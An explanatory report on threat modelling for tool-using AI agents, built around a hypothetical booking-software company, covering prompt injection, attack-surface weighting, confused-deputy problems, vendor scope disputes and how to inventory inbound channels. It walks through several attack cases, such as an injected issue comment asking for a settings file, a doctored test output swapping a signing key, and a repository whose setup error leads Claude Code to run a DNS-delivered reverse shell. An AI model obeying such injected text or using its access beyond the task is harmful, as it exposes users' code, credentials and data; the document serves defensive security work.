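# Threat modelling for AI agents that use tools: inbound channels, outbound paths and permissions

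## Agents, prompt injection and the attack surface

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with a set of tools. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. A coding agent given a bug report, for example, opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and reads the output. Other agents sort email or fill in web forms. All of them take in a great deal of text that their users did not write and act with access that their users granted them.

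Prompt injection exploits that combination. An attacker puts text into content the agent will read, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could abuse a system and what to change about it. For an agent, it can be based on three lists: the inbound channels for content, the outbound paths for data, and the permissions that determine how far one compromise reaches.

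For example, a company of a dozen people sells booking software to dental practices and publishes part of its code as open source. Its developers run a coding agent on their laptops. The agent can read the repository and the public issue tracker, fetch web pages, run shell commands and post to the team chat. One developer has also connected it to the support mailbox.

### The agent loop

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a coding agent as a model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. One turn of the loop runs like this:

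1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read on this turn: the system prompt, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions.
2. The model reads the context and writes a proposed tool call. The proposal names a tool and fills in its arguments, for instance the shell tool and the command that starts the test suite.
3. The harness executes the proposal or refuses it. The model only produces text, so every file read, file write and command goes through the harness.
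4. The harness appends the result to the context, whether that is a file's contents, a command's output or an error message, and the loop starts again.

The problem arises at step 4, because the result enters the same context as the user's request. Ordinary software can still refuse at step 3. Bouras and colleagues sort tool effects into reading, writing and executing, and executing is by far the broadest. An unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges.

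### Why a file can pass for an instruction

Suppose a developer at the booking company asks the agent to fix a bug listed in the issue tracker and follow the reproduction steps in the thread. A customer has listed three steps: install a certain library version, start the server, and load the attached calendar. Further down, a stranger has added a fourth step in the same style, asking whoever reproduces the bug to send the server's settings file to an outside address for comparison.

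All four steps are polite technical requests from people other than the developer. The developer asked the agent to follow instructions in the issue thread, so a blanket rule against doing so would not work. The agent has to judge which steps the developer would have wanted. A good model usually judges correctly, but no one can claim that it always will.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives its whole context as one sequence of text. The harness can label the parts (system prompt, user, tool result), and vendors train models to give the labels weight. But the labels are just more input to the same model, which has learned a tendency to respect them that no rule enforces. Databases had a similar problem when software executed user input as commands, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation. *Indirect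 Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes how the boundary between instructions and data collapses inside a shared context window, and adds that running the model on the user's own device does not restore it.

Hostile text can look harmless. Bouras and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a doctored test file prints an official-looking note during a test run. The note says that a signing key has changed and that the old one in the source code should be replaced. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge login tokens. Because the note mentions no password file or download, a filter for suspicious commands would not flag it.

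### The adversary

The attacker to plan for controls content but not code. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) calls this adversary a "malicious content provider": a website's author, a document's owner, or the operator of an outside service whose responses the agent reads. This person may never use the agent. Bouras and colleagues describe a similar attacker, who can steer the tool calls that the model proposes but cannot modify the harness, the tool wrappers or the stored permissions.

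For coding agents, "not code" means only that the attacker doesn't control the harness's own code. An agent that runs a repository's test suite executes whatever code the contributors put there. Bouras and colleagues point to pytest, a Python test runner, which imports the project's own modules. An attacker's contribution can therefore run on the developer's machine even if the attacker hasn't persuaded the model of anything.

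Dehghantanha lists four other adversaries: outsiders who talk to the agent directly, suppliers of poisoned packages or plugins, insiders, and anyone who takes over a service the agent relies on. The content provider needs the least access. At the booking company, a free account on the issue tracker is enough.

There is decent evidence that attackers plant instructions for AI agents on public web pages. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers searched a public web archive, which adds 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, for text aimed at AI agents. Some of it was pranks or harmless guidance, but some was malicious, including attempts to steal keys and delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, found pages with complete payment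 instructions for agents that can make payments. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google's scan also excluded social media, had no access to private mailboxes or repositories, and did not measure how many attempts worked.

The other half of the adversary model concerns the agent. Operators have to assume, as Dehghantanha puts it, that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a planning assumption, and it applies even though most injections against the best current models fail.

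### How often injections succeed

The newest published rates come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models on the company's own benchmarks, using attacks from the contests, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the injection results as of December 2026.

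The design of an earlier comparison, which Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, is documented in more detail. That test used 1,130 deduplicated attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the same 15-attempt figures for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

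| Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | The Space Lab |

The important gap is between 2.3% and 94.3%. The gap between 2.0% and 2.3% means little, because the December and July rows may come from different versions of the benchmark. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and host, and a company that swaps one model for another to save money may change its exposure by a factor of forty.

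Even low success rates give an attacker decent odds. If the 2% figure carried over to real deployments, someone who made fifteen attempts at each of fifty companies could expect to get into one of them. Success rates also vary greatly with test conditions. VentureBeat cited two results from the February 2026 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded. In a constrained coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

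Safeguards around the model have improved since. The Space Lab reports that in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone and in none of 129 scenarios once Anthropic turned on its filters for incoming content and risky actions. That is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, it would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The scenarios are not a random sample, because attackers choose which attacks to use.

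*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how an outside firm tested the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 72 scenarios run ten times each, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for that product and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is far from zero.

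A large set of successful test attacks may contain few distinct tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools against one small model, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had produced 7,132 and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger set, and in 11 against the other. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording tricks that worked, which left more near-copies in the larger set. The test was small, and the team chose the tasks because they were known weak spots, but the pattern recurred in three of four set-ups.

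Developers' own documents are hard to compare. When VentureBeat compared them in May 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI had published a single score against known attacks for one kind, and Google had published none. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and describes an automated attacker trained to find what those tests miss. The results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out two months after Opus 5, makes a qualified claim of results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it reports. By November, another card had appeared with its own injection section (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

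No published test has found a model that resists every attack. In the largest contest of this kind, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that some attacks succeeded against every model. The security vendor PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, achieves higher attack success rates against every provider's frontier models than rival tests do. PromptArmor has reason to publish high numbers because it sells protection, so its claim deserves some skepticism. Even the lowest rates, though, are reason to plan for a successful injection.

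### Four questions

Threat modelling usually involves answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job?

For the booking company, the answer to "what are we building" is an inventory. It has to cover the agent as the developers actually run it, including the support mailbox, even though only one person connected it. The answer to "what can go wrong" is a list of attack paths, each a feasible chain from content that an attacker can write to a harm that the attacker wants. Threat catalogues such as STRIDE can help identify them. "What will we do about it" might mean disconnecting the mailbox, blocking a route out, removing a permission, or accepting a risk and recording that decision. "Did we do a good job" means testing that the controls hold, and revisiting the inventory whenever the agent gains a tool.

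A company that starts by buying an injection filter has answered the third question without answering the first two. The filter may help, but nobody at the company can say which paths it was meant to block or which remain open when it misses an injection.

### The attack surface

The inventory builds on the older idea of an attack surface. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether a new version of Windows was more secure than the old one. Counting known bugs misses the bugs nobody has found and treats a trivial bug like a disastrous one, so they counted opportunities for attack instead, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. They claimed only that this method could compare similar systems.

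Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this into a formal definition. A system's attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points. An entry point is a method (a function in the program) that receives data from the system's environment, and an exit point is a method that sends data out. Writing to a log file counts as sending.
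- C is the set of channels by which someone can connect to the system, such as a network socket.
- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are persistent items, such as files, cookies or database records, that an entry point reads or an exit point writes.

The obvious way to measure the surface is to count its members. Manadhata and colleagues warn that this misleads, because it assumes that every resource contributes equally. A method that runs with full administrator rights offers an attacker far more than one that runs as an ordinary user. They therefore give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio, which divides the harm an attacker could do with it by the work of getting the access rights to use it. Damage potential depends on the privilege of a method, the protocol of a channel or the type of a data item. The measure of the whole surface is again a triple, with one sum of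 ratios for each set:

⟨ Σ der(m) for m in M, Σ der(c) for c in C, Σ der(d) for d in I ⟩

An example with made-up numbers shows why the weighting matters. The booking company's agent reads the public issue tracker and a folder of design documents that only staff can edit. Suppose an injection through either could do 10 units of damage, but takes 1 unit of effort through the tracker and 20 through the folder. The ratios of damage to effort are 10 and 0.5, so cutting off the folder would halve the number of channels but remove less than 5% of the exposure.

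Manadhata and colleagues tried their method on mail and file-transfer servers and checked it with a survey of twenty system administrators and an analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins. Nothing in that evidence concerns language models. What carries over is the vocabulary and the habit of weighting, and the triple maps fairly well onto the three lists for an agent:

| List | Counterpart in the 2007 definition | At the booking company |
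|---|---|---|
| Inbound channels | Entry points, the channels that feed them, and the data items they read | Issue tracker, web pages, support mailbox |
| Outbound paths | Exit points, the channels they use, and the data items they write | Shell commands with network access, team chat |
| Permissions | The privileges and access rights behind the ratio | Whatever the developer's account can read or change |

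The triple does not include permissions. In a conventional server, permissions are attributes of particular methods, so it makes sense to record them there. An agent typically has one set of permissions that is available through every inbound channel, which is a good reason to list them separately.

The 2007 model uses the system's user to represent the attacker, who mostly connects and sends data directly. With an agent, the user is the person to protect, and the attacker writes into files, pages and messages that the agent will read later. Untrusted data items, which are an indirect way into a mail server, therefore become the main way into an agent.

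An agent's attack surface differs most from a conventional program's in how inbound channels connect to outbound paths. In a conventional program, the source code determines these connections. A login form passes its input to the authentication module, and an engineer can trace the calls and rule out most other routes. In an agent, the model picks the next tool call after reading everything in its context, so a comment it reads in the issue tracker can shape a message it later posts to the team chat. An agent with six inbound channels and five outbound paths has thirty possible routes, all of them open unless the harness closes some.

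This makes the session, one run of the agent with one continuous context, the natural unit for comparing the lists. Two entries can combine if they meet in the same session, or if one session writes something that a later one reads. It also changes the ratio. A rough version for an agent would be:

exposure of an inbound channel ≈ greatest damage that the session's permissions allow ÷ effort of writing to that channel

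The agent's permissions affect the risk from every channel in the session. If a developer gives the agent a key for deploying to the live servers, the issue tracker becomes more dangerous even though the tracker itself hasn't changed. The "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is the best-known example of elements that are tolerable separately but dangerous together.

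### The confused deputy

Long before there were agents, security engineers called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. For example, a service might compile code for customers and keep a billing file that only the service may write to. If a customer asks it to save debugging output and gives the billing file's name as the destination, the service overwrites its own billing records. Checking either party's access rights would not reveal a problem, because the customer never had access to the file and the service wrote only where it was allowed to write.

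Bouras and colleagues apply the idea to coding agents. The harness has the developer's privileges, but the model chooses which files and commands the harness uses them on. If a stranger's comment in the issue tracker influences that choice, the stranger is using the developer's authority. The operating system lets the harness read the settings file because the developer is allowed to read it.

A remedy therefore has to tie authority to the task. In the system that Bouras and colleagues built, the harness sets the maximum permissions based on the user's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent reads any of the files. Each sub-agent then gets only the permissions its step needs. They tested five repair tasks with injections in five places, three times each, for 75 runs per arrangement of permissions. The injected action went through in 3 runs under their arrangement, compared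 with 33 to 47 under three more conventional ones. The agent completed 68 of the 75 repairs under their arrangement and 68 to 72 under the others.

In a small experiment on Python projects, Bouras and colleagues tested a design that blocks the tool call resulting from an injection but does not try to stop the injected text from influencing the model. They note that an injection can still misuse any authority the agent legitimately holds for the task, and that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data to the wrong place.

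## Setting the scope and deciding whom to trust

A threat model for an agent starts with a description of one deployment: the task, the session, the machine, the assets to protect, and who operates each part. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets rather than attacks, and modelling the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents.

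### The booking company's deployment

The booking company has 12 code repositories, one of them public. Its description might look like this:

- Task: fix issues that people report on the public repository, and leave each change for a developer to review.
- Session: from the moment a developer assigns an issue until the fix is ready.
- Machine: the developer's laptop, under the developer's own account.
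- Access: a token (a stored credential) that reads all 12 repositories, a connector to the support mailbox, web access, a shell, the team chat and one third-party MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. This one looks up documentation for software libraries, and an outside firm runs it.
- Assets: the private source code, customers' emails, the credentials on the laptop, and the integrity of the public code, which dental practices install.

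The task needs to be specific because an agent may be able to do things it has no authority to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A list of the systems the agent can reach would not reveal this problem.

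The booking company's description already shows a mismatch between the agent's task and its access. The task concerns one repository, but the token gives access to 12, and fixing a public issue rarely requires customers' email. Microsoft also suggests deciding early what the system should never do. The booking company might decide that the agent should never send private code outside the company or deploy to the live servers.

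The last part of the description is who operates each component. OpenAI distinguishes harnesses by where they run. A local harness runs on a device or server that the company controls, although prompts, file contents and tool results may still go to a model provider. A remote harness runs outside the user's device, and either the company or a platform provider may operate it. In a mixed deployment, a remote harness directs tools or connectors inside the company's infrastructure, and the company still operates those tools and connectors even when the request comes from outside. Wherever the harness runs, the agent's isolation depends on the surrounding environment, not on the harness alone.

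The booking company uses a local harness:

| Part | Who operates it | What the booking company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, harness and shell | The booking company | Settings, accounts, isolation |
| Model | Model provider | Which model to use and what data to send it |
| Repositories and issue tracker | Code-hosting service | Who can write, and what the token can read |
| Support mailbox | Email provider | Whether to connect it, and to which folders |
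| MCP server | Outside firm | Whether to connect it and what to send it |

Moving the agent to a provider's cloud would change the first row. For example, when Claude Code runs on the web, Anthropic puts each session in an isolated virtual machine, limits its network access by default and gives it a narrowly scoped credential. The laptop would be much less exposed, but the company would still choose which repositories and servers to connect, and it couldn't rely on Anthropic to vet those servers. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

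### Who can write it?

Trust in a piece of content should depend on who can write it, not which system delivers it. People often get this wrong because they sort systems into internal and external. The support mailbox is a company account behind a password, but anyone with an email address can put text in it, so its contents are about as trustworthy as text submitted through a public web form.

The same applies to private repositories. Suppose one of the 11 connects the booking software to X-ray equipment, and the manufacturer's engineers can open pull requests (proposed changes that someone at the company reviews) on it. Making the repository private limits who can read it, but the pull requests still contain text from outside the company, and the agent reads that text whenever a developer asks for help with a review. A change that a colleague has approved and merged deserves more trust,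 since an attacker would have to get it past the reviewer. But reviewers mostly look for bad code and might not notice a sentence aimed at an agent.

One document can have several authors. If a developer pastes a customer's complaint into an internal ticket, the customer wrote that part of the ticket. Logs from the company's own server can include whatever a visitor typed as a username. If the agent saves a summary of a web page, the page's author has influenced the summary.

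OpenAI recommends a stricter policy of treating everything the agent retrieves as untrusted, and says that untrusted content should never be enough to authorise a consequential action. That's a good rule for deciding what the agent may do, but it doesn't help a small team decide which channel to deal with first. Looking at who writes the content in each channel does help, because it gives a rough idea of the attacker's effort, one of the two terms in the exposure ratio. By that measure, the public issue tracker is a much higher priority than the staff's design documents.

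### What vendors leave out of scope

A company's scope also depends on which threats its suppliers consider their responsibility. Several vendors and security researchers disagreed about this in 2026.

One dispute concerned OpenCode, an open-source coding agent from Anomaly. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), the security firm Pillar Security found that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine. During sign-in, the server supplies the address of a login page, and OpenCode passed that address to a command shell without sanitizing it. The attack worked only if the developer had added the server and started the sign-in. The server could have been harmless when it was added and become malicious later, after a break-in or a change in the domain's ownership.

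Pillar reported the flaw privately on August 29. Pillar says Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers are outside its threat model. Anomaly fixed the flaw anyway on September 28, but its release notes did not mention a security problem, and it did not request a CVE, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports Pillar's warning that companies may not realise they need to upgrade.

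Anomaly's position is reasonable in general. Its security policy puts servers that users configure "outside our trust boundary", and there is a limit to what the agent can do if a user connects a malicious program. A fork's copy of OpenCode's policy adds that the permission system does not provide isolation, and that anyone who needs isolation should run the agent in a container or virtual machine. Anomaly does not dismiss every report, since it published advisories for other code-execution flaws in 2026.

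Santilli reports in *The repository that runs code* that he got the same answer about an earlier OpenCode version, which ran commands listed in a repository's configuration file. He respects the maintainers' decision and says they documented it clearly. But he objects that developers think of configuration files as data, so few would expect a downloaded project to run anything just because they opened it in an agent.

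Anomaly's exclusion is more convincing for local MCP servers than for remote ones. A local server is a program on the developer's machine, so it can already run code there. A developer who adds a remote server agrees to exchange data with it, not to let it run commands on their machine. The error was also in OpenCode's own handling of the address, and a nearly identical bug in another tool, mcp-remote, received a CVE in 2025. However, Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 out of 10 seems high for an attack that only works when a developer starts the sign-in.

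The other dispute is about the prompt that asks a developer to trust a project folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a case that could easily arise at the booking company. A maintainer trusts their own repository. Months later, a stranger opens a pull request that includes a configuration file. The maintainer switches to that branch and starts Claude Code to review it, and Claude Code runs a command from the file before the maintainer has asked for anything.

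Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. In its trust model, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the developer later checks out there, including other branches. It noted that Microsoft's VS Code editor follows the same rule. The researcher agreed that this was how the model worked but disagreed with it, because trusting a repository is different from trusting everyone who might open a pull request against it.

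Other researchers have had similar replies:

- Tego AI (2026), a security vendor, reported that a project could make Claude Code read a file outside its folder and send the contents to the model. Anthropic closed the report, saying that the trust prompt is the security boundary.
- Anthropic and Microsoft both cited folder trust when they declined reports from Forever Security about the browsers built into their coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.
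- ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes a related case, in which OX Security reported that Anthropic's MCP code would run any command in a server's configuration. Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change. OX objected that developers are not security engineers.

The vendors' position has some merit. Running a project's tests already executes its contributors' code, so a hostile project can do harm even if the agent has no flaws. If the agent asked for approval after every change, developers would soon stop reading the requests. Many developers also already know VS Code's rule.

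But the prompt is only useful if the developer can give an informed answer. Tego AI argues that it appears when the developer is least informed, before they have seen anything the repository does. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, told Help Net Security that coding agents are unusable without trust, so everyone grants it. As a compromise, Immersive Labs proposes recording a fingerprint of each configuration file when the developer grants trust, and asking again, naming the file, if one changes. Immersive Labs admits that some people would click through that prompt too, but it would appear far less often than a prompt after every change. All these firms have a commercial interest in alarming findings, but the compromise still looks better than one permanent approval.

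It is also hard to predict how vendors will apply the rule. Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, though the two may have differed in some important way. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that a project defines, yet Immersive Labs reported that the command ran without one. And approval doesn't excuse every flaw, since users can't meaningfully approve settings that a dialog hides. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes how VS Code's dialog for installing MCP servers showed five fields and silently saved five more. That flaw did receive a CVE, and Microsoft fixed it.

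Whoever is right in these disputes, a company's own threat model should include any threat that a vendor excludes, because the vendor may never fix the flaw or may fix it without an announcement. The booking company should assume that its MCP server could become malicious, and that any branch from an outside pull request could contain settings an attacker wrote.

### Choosing a method

Several published methods can help a team work out what could go wrong. They do different jobs:

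| Method | What it is | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | A systematic check of every part | Attacks in which each part works as designed |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems | Knowledge of how attackers behave | Which techniques would work on this deployment |
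| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten named risks | Shared names and suggested fixes | How one risk leads to another |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | A check for parts the team forgot | Where an attacker would start |
| Scenarios by zone | Five areas that an attack can pass through | Whole attack paths | Scenarios that nobody on the team thinks of |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, names ten risks: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. One attack can involve several of these. If a comment on the issue tracker led the booking company's agent to copy private code to an outside address, at least the first three would apply.

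The names make it easier to look up fixes and talk to auditors. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes how OWASP matched its ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. He stresses OWASP's caveat that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so a company can meet every matching requirement and still have an open attack path.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Schneider uses it near the end of an analysis to check for layers the team has overlooked. At the booking company, the team might consider the evaluation and observability layer and ask whether anyone records the agent's actions.

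Schneider's method starts with scenarios. The analyst picks a place where an attacker could write something and follows the attacker's content through five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. In each zone, the analyst asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails.

At the booking company, a hostile comment would enter through the issue tracker. In the planning zone, the comment might lead the agent to believe that the fix depends on a file in a private repository. In the tool zone, the agent would use its token to read the file and include part of the file in a web request. If the agent kept notes between sessions, the comment could also influence later work. The fifth zone doesn't apply because the agent works alone.

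### Components first, then paths

Schneider argues that STRIDE misses multi-step attacks when analysts apply it one component at a time. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. He imagines a review of a similar assistant in which every component passes because the mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters its inputs, access controls protect the system prompt, and the tool connectors check permissions.

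The attack can still succeed, because it doesn't have to forge an identity or break a login. The email affects what the assistant retrieves and therefore what it plans, and the assistant then uses permitted tools to send data out. Schneider says STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that stays in the context and shapes later steps.

OpenAI seems to recommend the opposite starting point, which is its main disagreement with Schneider. Its guide says that threat modelling is easier on discrete components than on broad systems, and suggests starting with credentials, the runtime, the points that enforce policy, and the tools. But it also tells teams to trace the path from untrusted content to the requested action, and to find an independent boundary that limits the effect. Schneider says that his method supplements traditional threat modelling.

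Schneider's example of what a review of separate components can miss is an illustration rather than a record of a failed review, although he says he keeps finding incomplete results in real reviews. A careful analyst would still learn quite a lot from the components alone. At the booking company, an analyst who checked the issue tracker for tampering would find that strangers can write there, and one who checked web access for information disclosure would find that the agent can send data to any address.

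Neither finding looks urgent, though, because a public tracker exists to collect comments from strangers and a coding agent has to look things up. Together with a token for 11 private repositories, they complete the lethal trifecta, and a review that examines each component separately can miss that. Schneider is right about this weakness, but it comes from how people apply STRIDE. By his own account, an analyst who applied it to the whole path would catch the attack.

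Some practical evidence supports looking at whole paths. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran their own scanner on the code of a representative agent with five kinds of tools. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four threats were of medium severity, and in each of them data passed from one component to another without a check. Teams often postpone fixing such problems, but together these four meant that nothing checked a user's input anywhere on its way to the database.

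Leath and Huang credit MAESTRO for this insight. But they also switched on the scanner's attack-path analysis, so it isn't clear how much MAESTRO's seven layers contributed. The scanner works mainly on the first three layers, which are the most visible in code, so it would reveal little about how a company has set up its machines or who can write to its mailbox.

Microsoft reports a similar pattern from many teams, whose AI systems tend to fail where components meet rather than at the most obvious boundaries.

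A component review is still worth doing because it raises questions that a scenario may leave out. OpenAI suggests asking what an attacker could do with each stolen credential. An attacker with the booking company's token could read all 12 repositories even without an injection, which a team that thought only about hostile comments might overlook. The booking company should therefore review its components first, to list the inbound channels, outbound paths and permissions, and then trace the paths between them. The OWASP list and MAESTRO's layers are most useful after that, to check for anything the team has missed.

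## Listing the inbound channels

An inbound channel is any route by which content reaches the model's context or the harness's settings. This includes everything the harness loads on its own, as well as the systems developers connect on purpose. One system can contain several channels if staff write some parts and strangers write others. If asked for a list, the booking company's developers would probably name only what they connected, which is the repositories, the issue tracker, the support mailbox, the web and the MCP server, and they would count each as one channel.

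### The procedure

A fuller list takes four steps:

1. Start from the tools and connectors, and write down everything each one returns, field by field. An issue tracker returns titles, descriptions, comments, usernames and attachments, and different people may control each of them.
2. Add what the harness loads by itself, such as instruction files, settings, the descriptions of the available tools and, in some coding agents, recent commit messages.
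3. Add what persists from earlier sessions, including saved notes, summaries of old conversations and any search index of documents.
4. Run a few typical tasks and compare the list with a log of what actually entered the context.

The user chooses very little of what the model reads. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes how the harness adds source files, issues, configuration and compiler messages to the user's request. Most repositories are too large for the context window, so a retrieval system picks the pieces that look relevant.

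Labels on tools can help a little with step 1. Microsoft (2026) is adding annotations to the tools in its remote MCP server for Azure DevOps, its code-hosting and project-management service. The annotations mark tools as read-only, destructive or "openWorld", which in the protocol means that a tool deals with outside parties. A read-only label is fairly reassuring about permissions, but it doesn't make a tool safe as an inbound channel, because hostile text gets in through reading.

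Step 4 is possible because the harness assembles the context and can record it. Many coding agents save a transcript of each session, which is enough for a small company. Larger companies can buy tools for this. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) describes a registry that finds more than 20 types of local agents, including MCP servers, and a separate product that writes audit logs for coding agents. A registry could reveal a server that a developer connected without telling anyone, but it would not show what text came through the server, so it can't replace the log.

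The booking company can easily make the log more informative by putting a different nonsense word in every field of a test issue, including the title, the attachment's filename and a comment that the web page doesn't display. It then asks the agent to fix the issue and searches the transcript for each word. Any word that turns up came through a field that needs to be on the list. The same method works for a test email or a page on the company's own website.

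### What to record about each channel

Each entry needs answers to four questions. The most important is who can write to the channel, since that largely determines the attacker's effort.

It also matters whether a person sees the content before the agent does. A developer who reads an issue before assigning it may notice a strange request. How often this happens depends on how the company uses the agent. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy. At L3, a developer supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At L4, the developer reviews only the finished result, so the agent may have acted on an issue thread that nobody at the company has read.

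The remaining questions are whether the agent reads the content automatically, and whether the content can include text that people don't see. An agent reads content automatically if the content loads at the start of every session, or if the session itself starts without a person. Simon Willison (2026) describes a case of the second kind, which the researcher Adnan Khan found at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline used Claude Code to sort incoming issues on its public GitHub repository. A session started whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, and the prompt included the issue's title, so a stranger could start the agent and write part of its prompt. The agent could also run shell commands.

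Web pages and emails can contain hidden text in the background colour, and an image can contain words too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for a model that reads images. Images need their own entry partly because searching a transcript for a nonsense word won't find it inside a picture.

### Repository files and packages

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories, instruction files and MCP responses as ways for an attacker to reach a coding agent. Git histories are easy to forget, but they keep text that has since been deleted from a file. An agent investigating when a bug first appeared may well read a malicious instruction that is no longer in the current version.

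Packages, the libraries that a project downloads and builds on, bring in text as well as code. The agent reads their documentation, opens their source files when something breaks, and receives whatever they print during installation. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, built a demonstration around that last route. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a repository in which every file looks ordinary:

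- The setup notes tell the reader to install the requirements and then run an initialisation command.
- The package refuses to work until someone has run that command, and its error message names the command to run.
- The command starts a script that looks up a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and runs whatever text the record contains.

The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. It installed the package, hit the error, and ran the command the error message recommended. The DNS record held an instruction to open a connection to the attacker's server, which gave the attacker an interactive shell under the developer's account. The developer saw only two lines of routine setup output. The attacker could later change the payload by editing the DNS record, without touching the repository.

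The attack used two inbound channels, the setup notes and the error message. Neither contained anything false, because the package did need the command. An injection filter would have had little to detect, and a person who followed the same notes by hand would have suffered the same attack. The harmful text came through DNS and went straight to the shell, so the model never read it, and DNS was not an inbound channel by the definition above. An inventory should therefore note which channels deliver code that the agent will run, as well as which deliver text that it will read.

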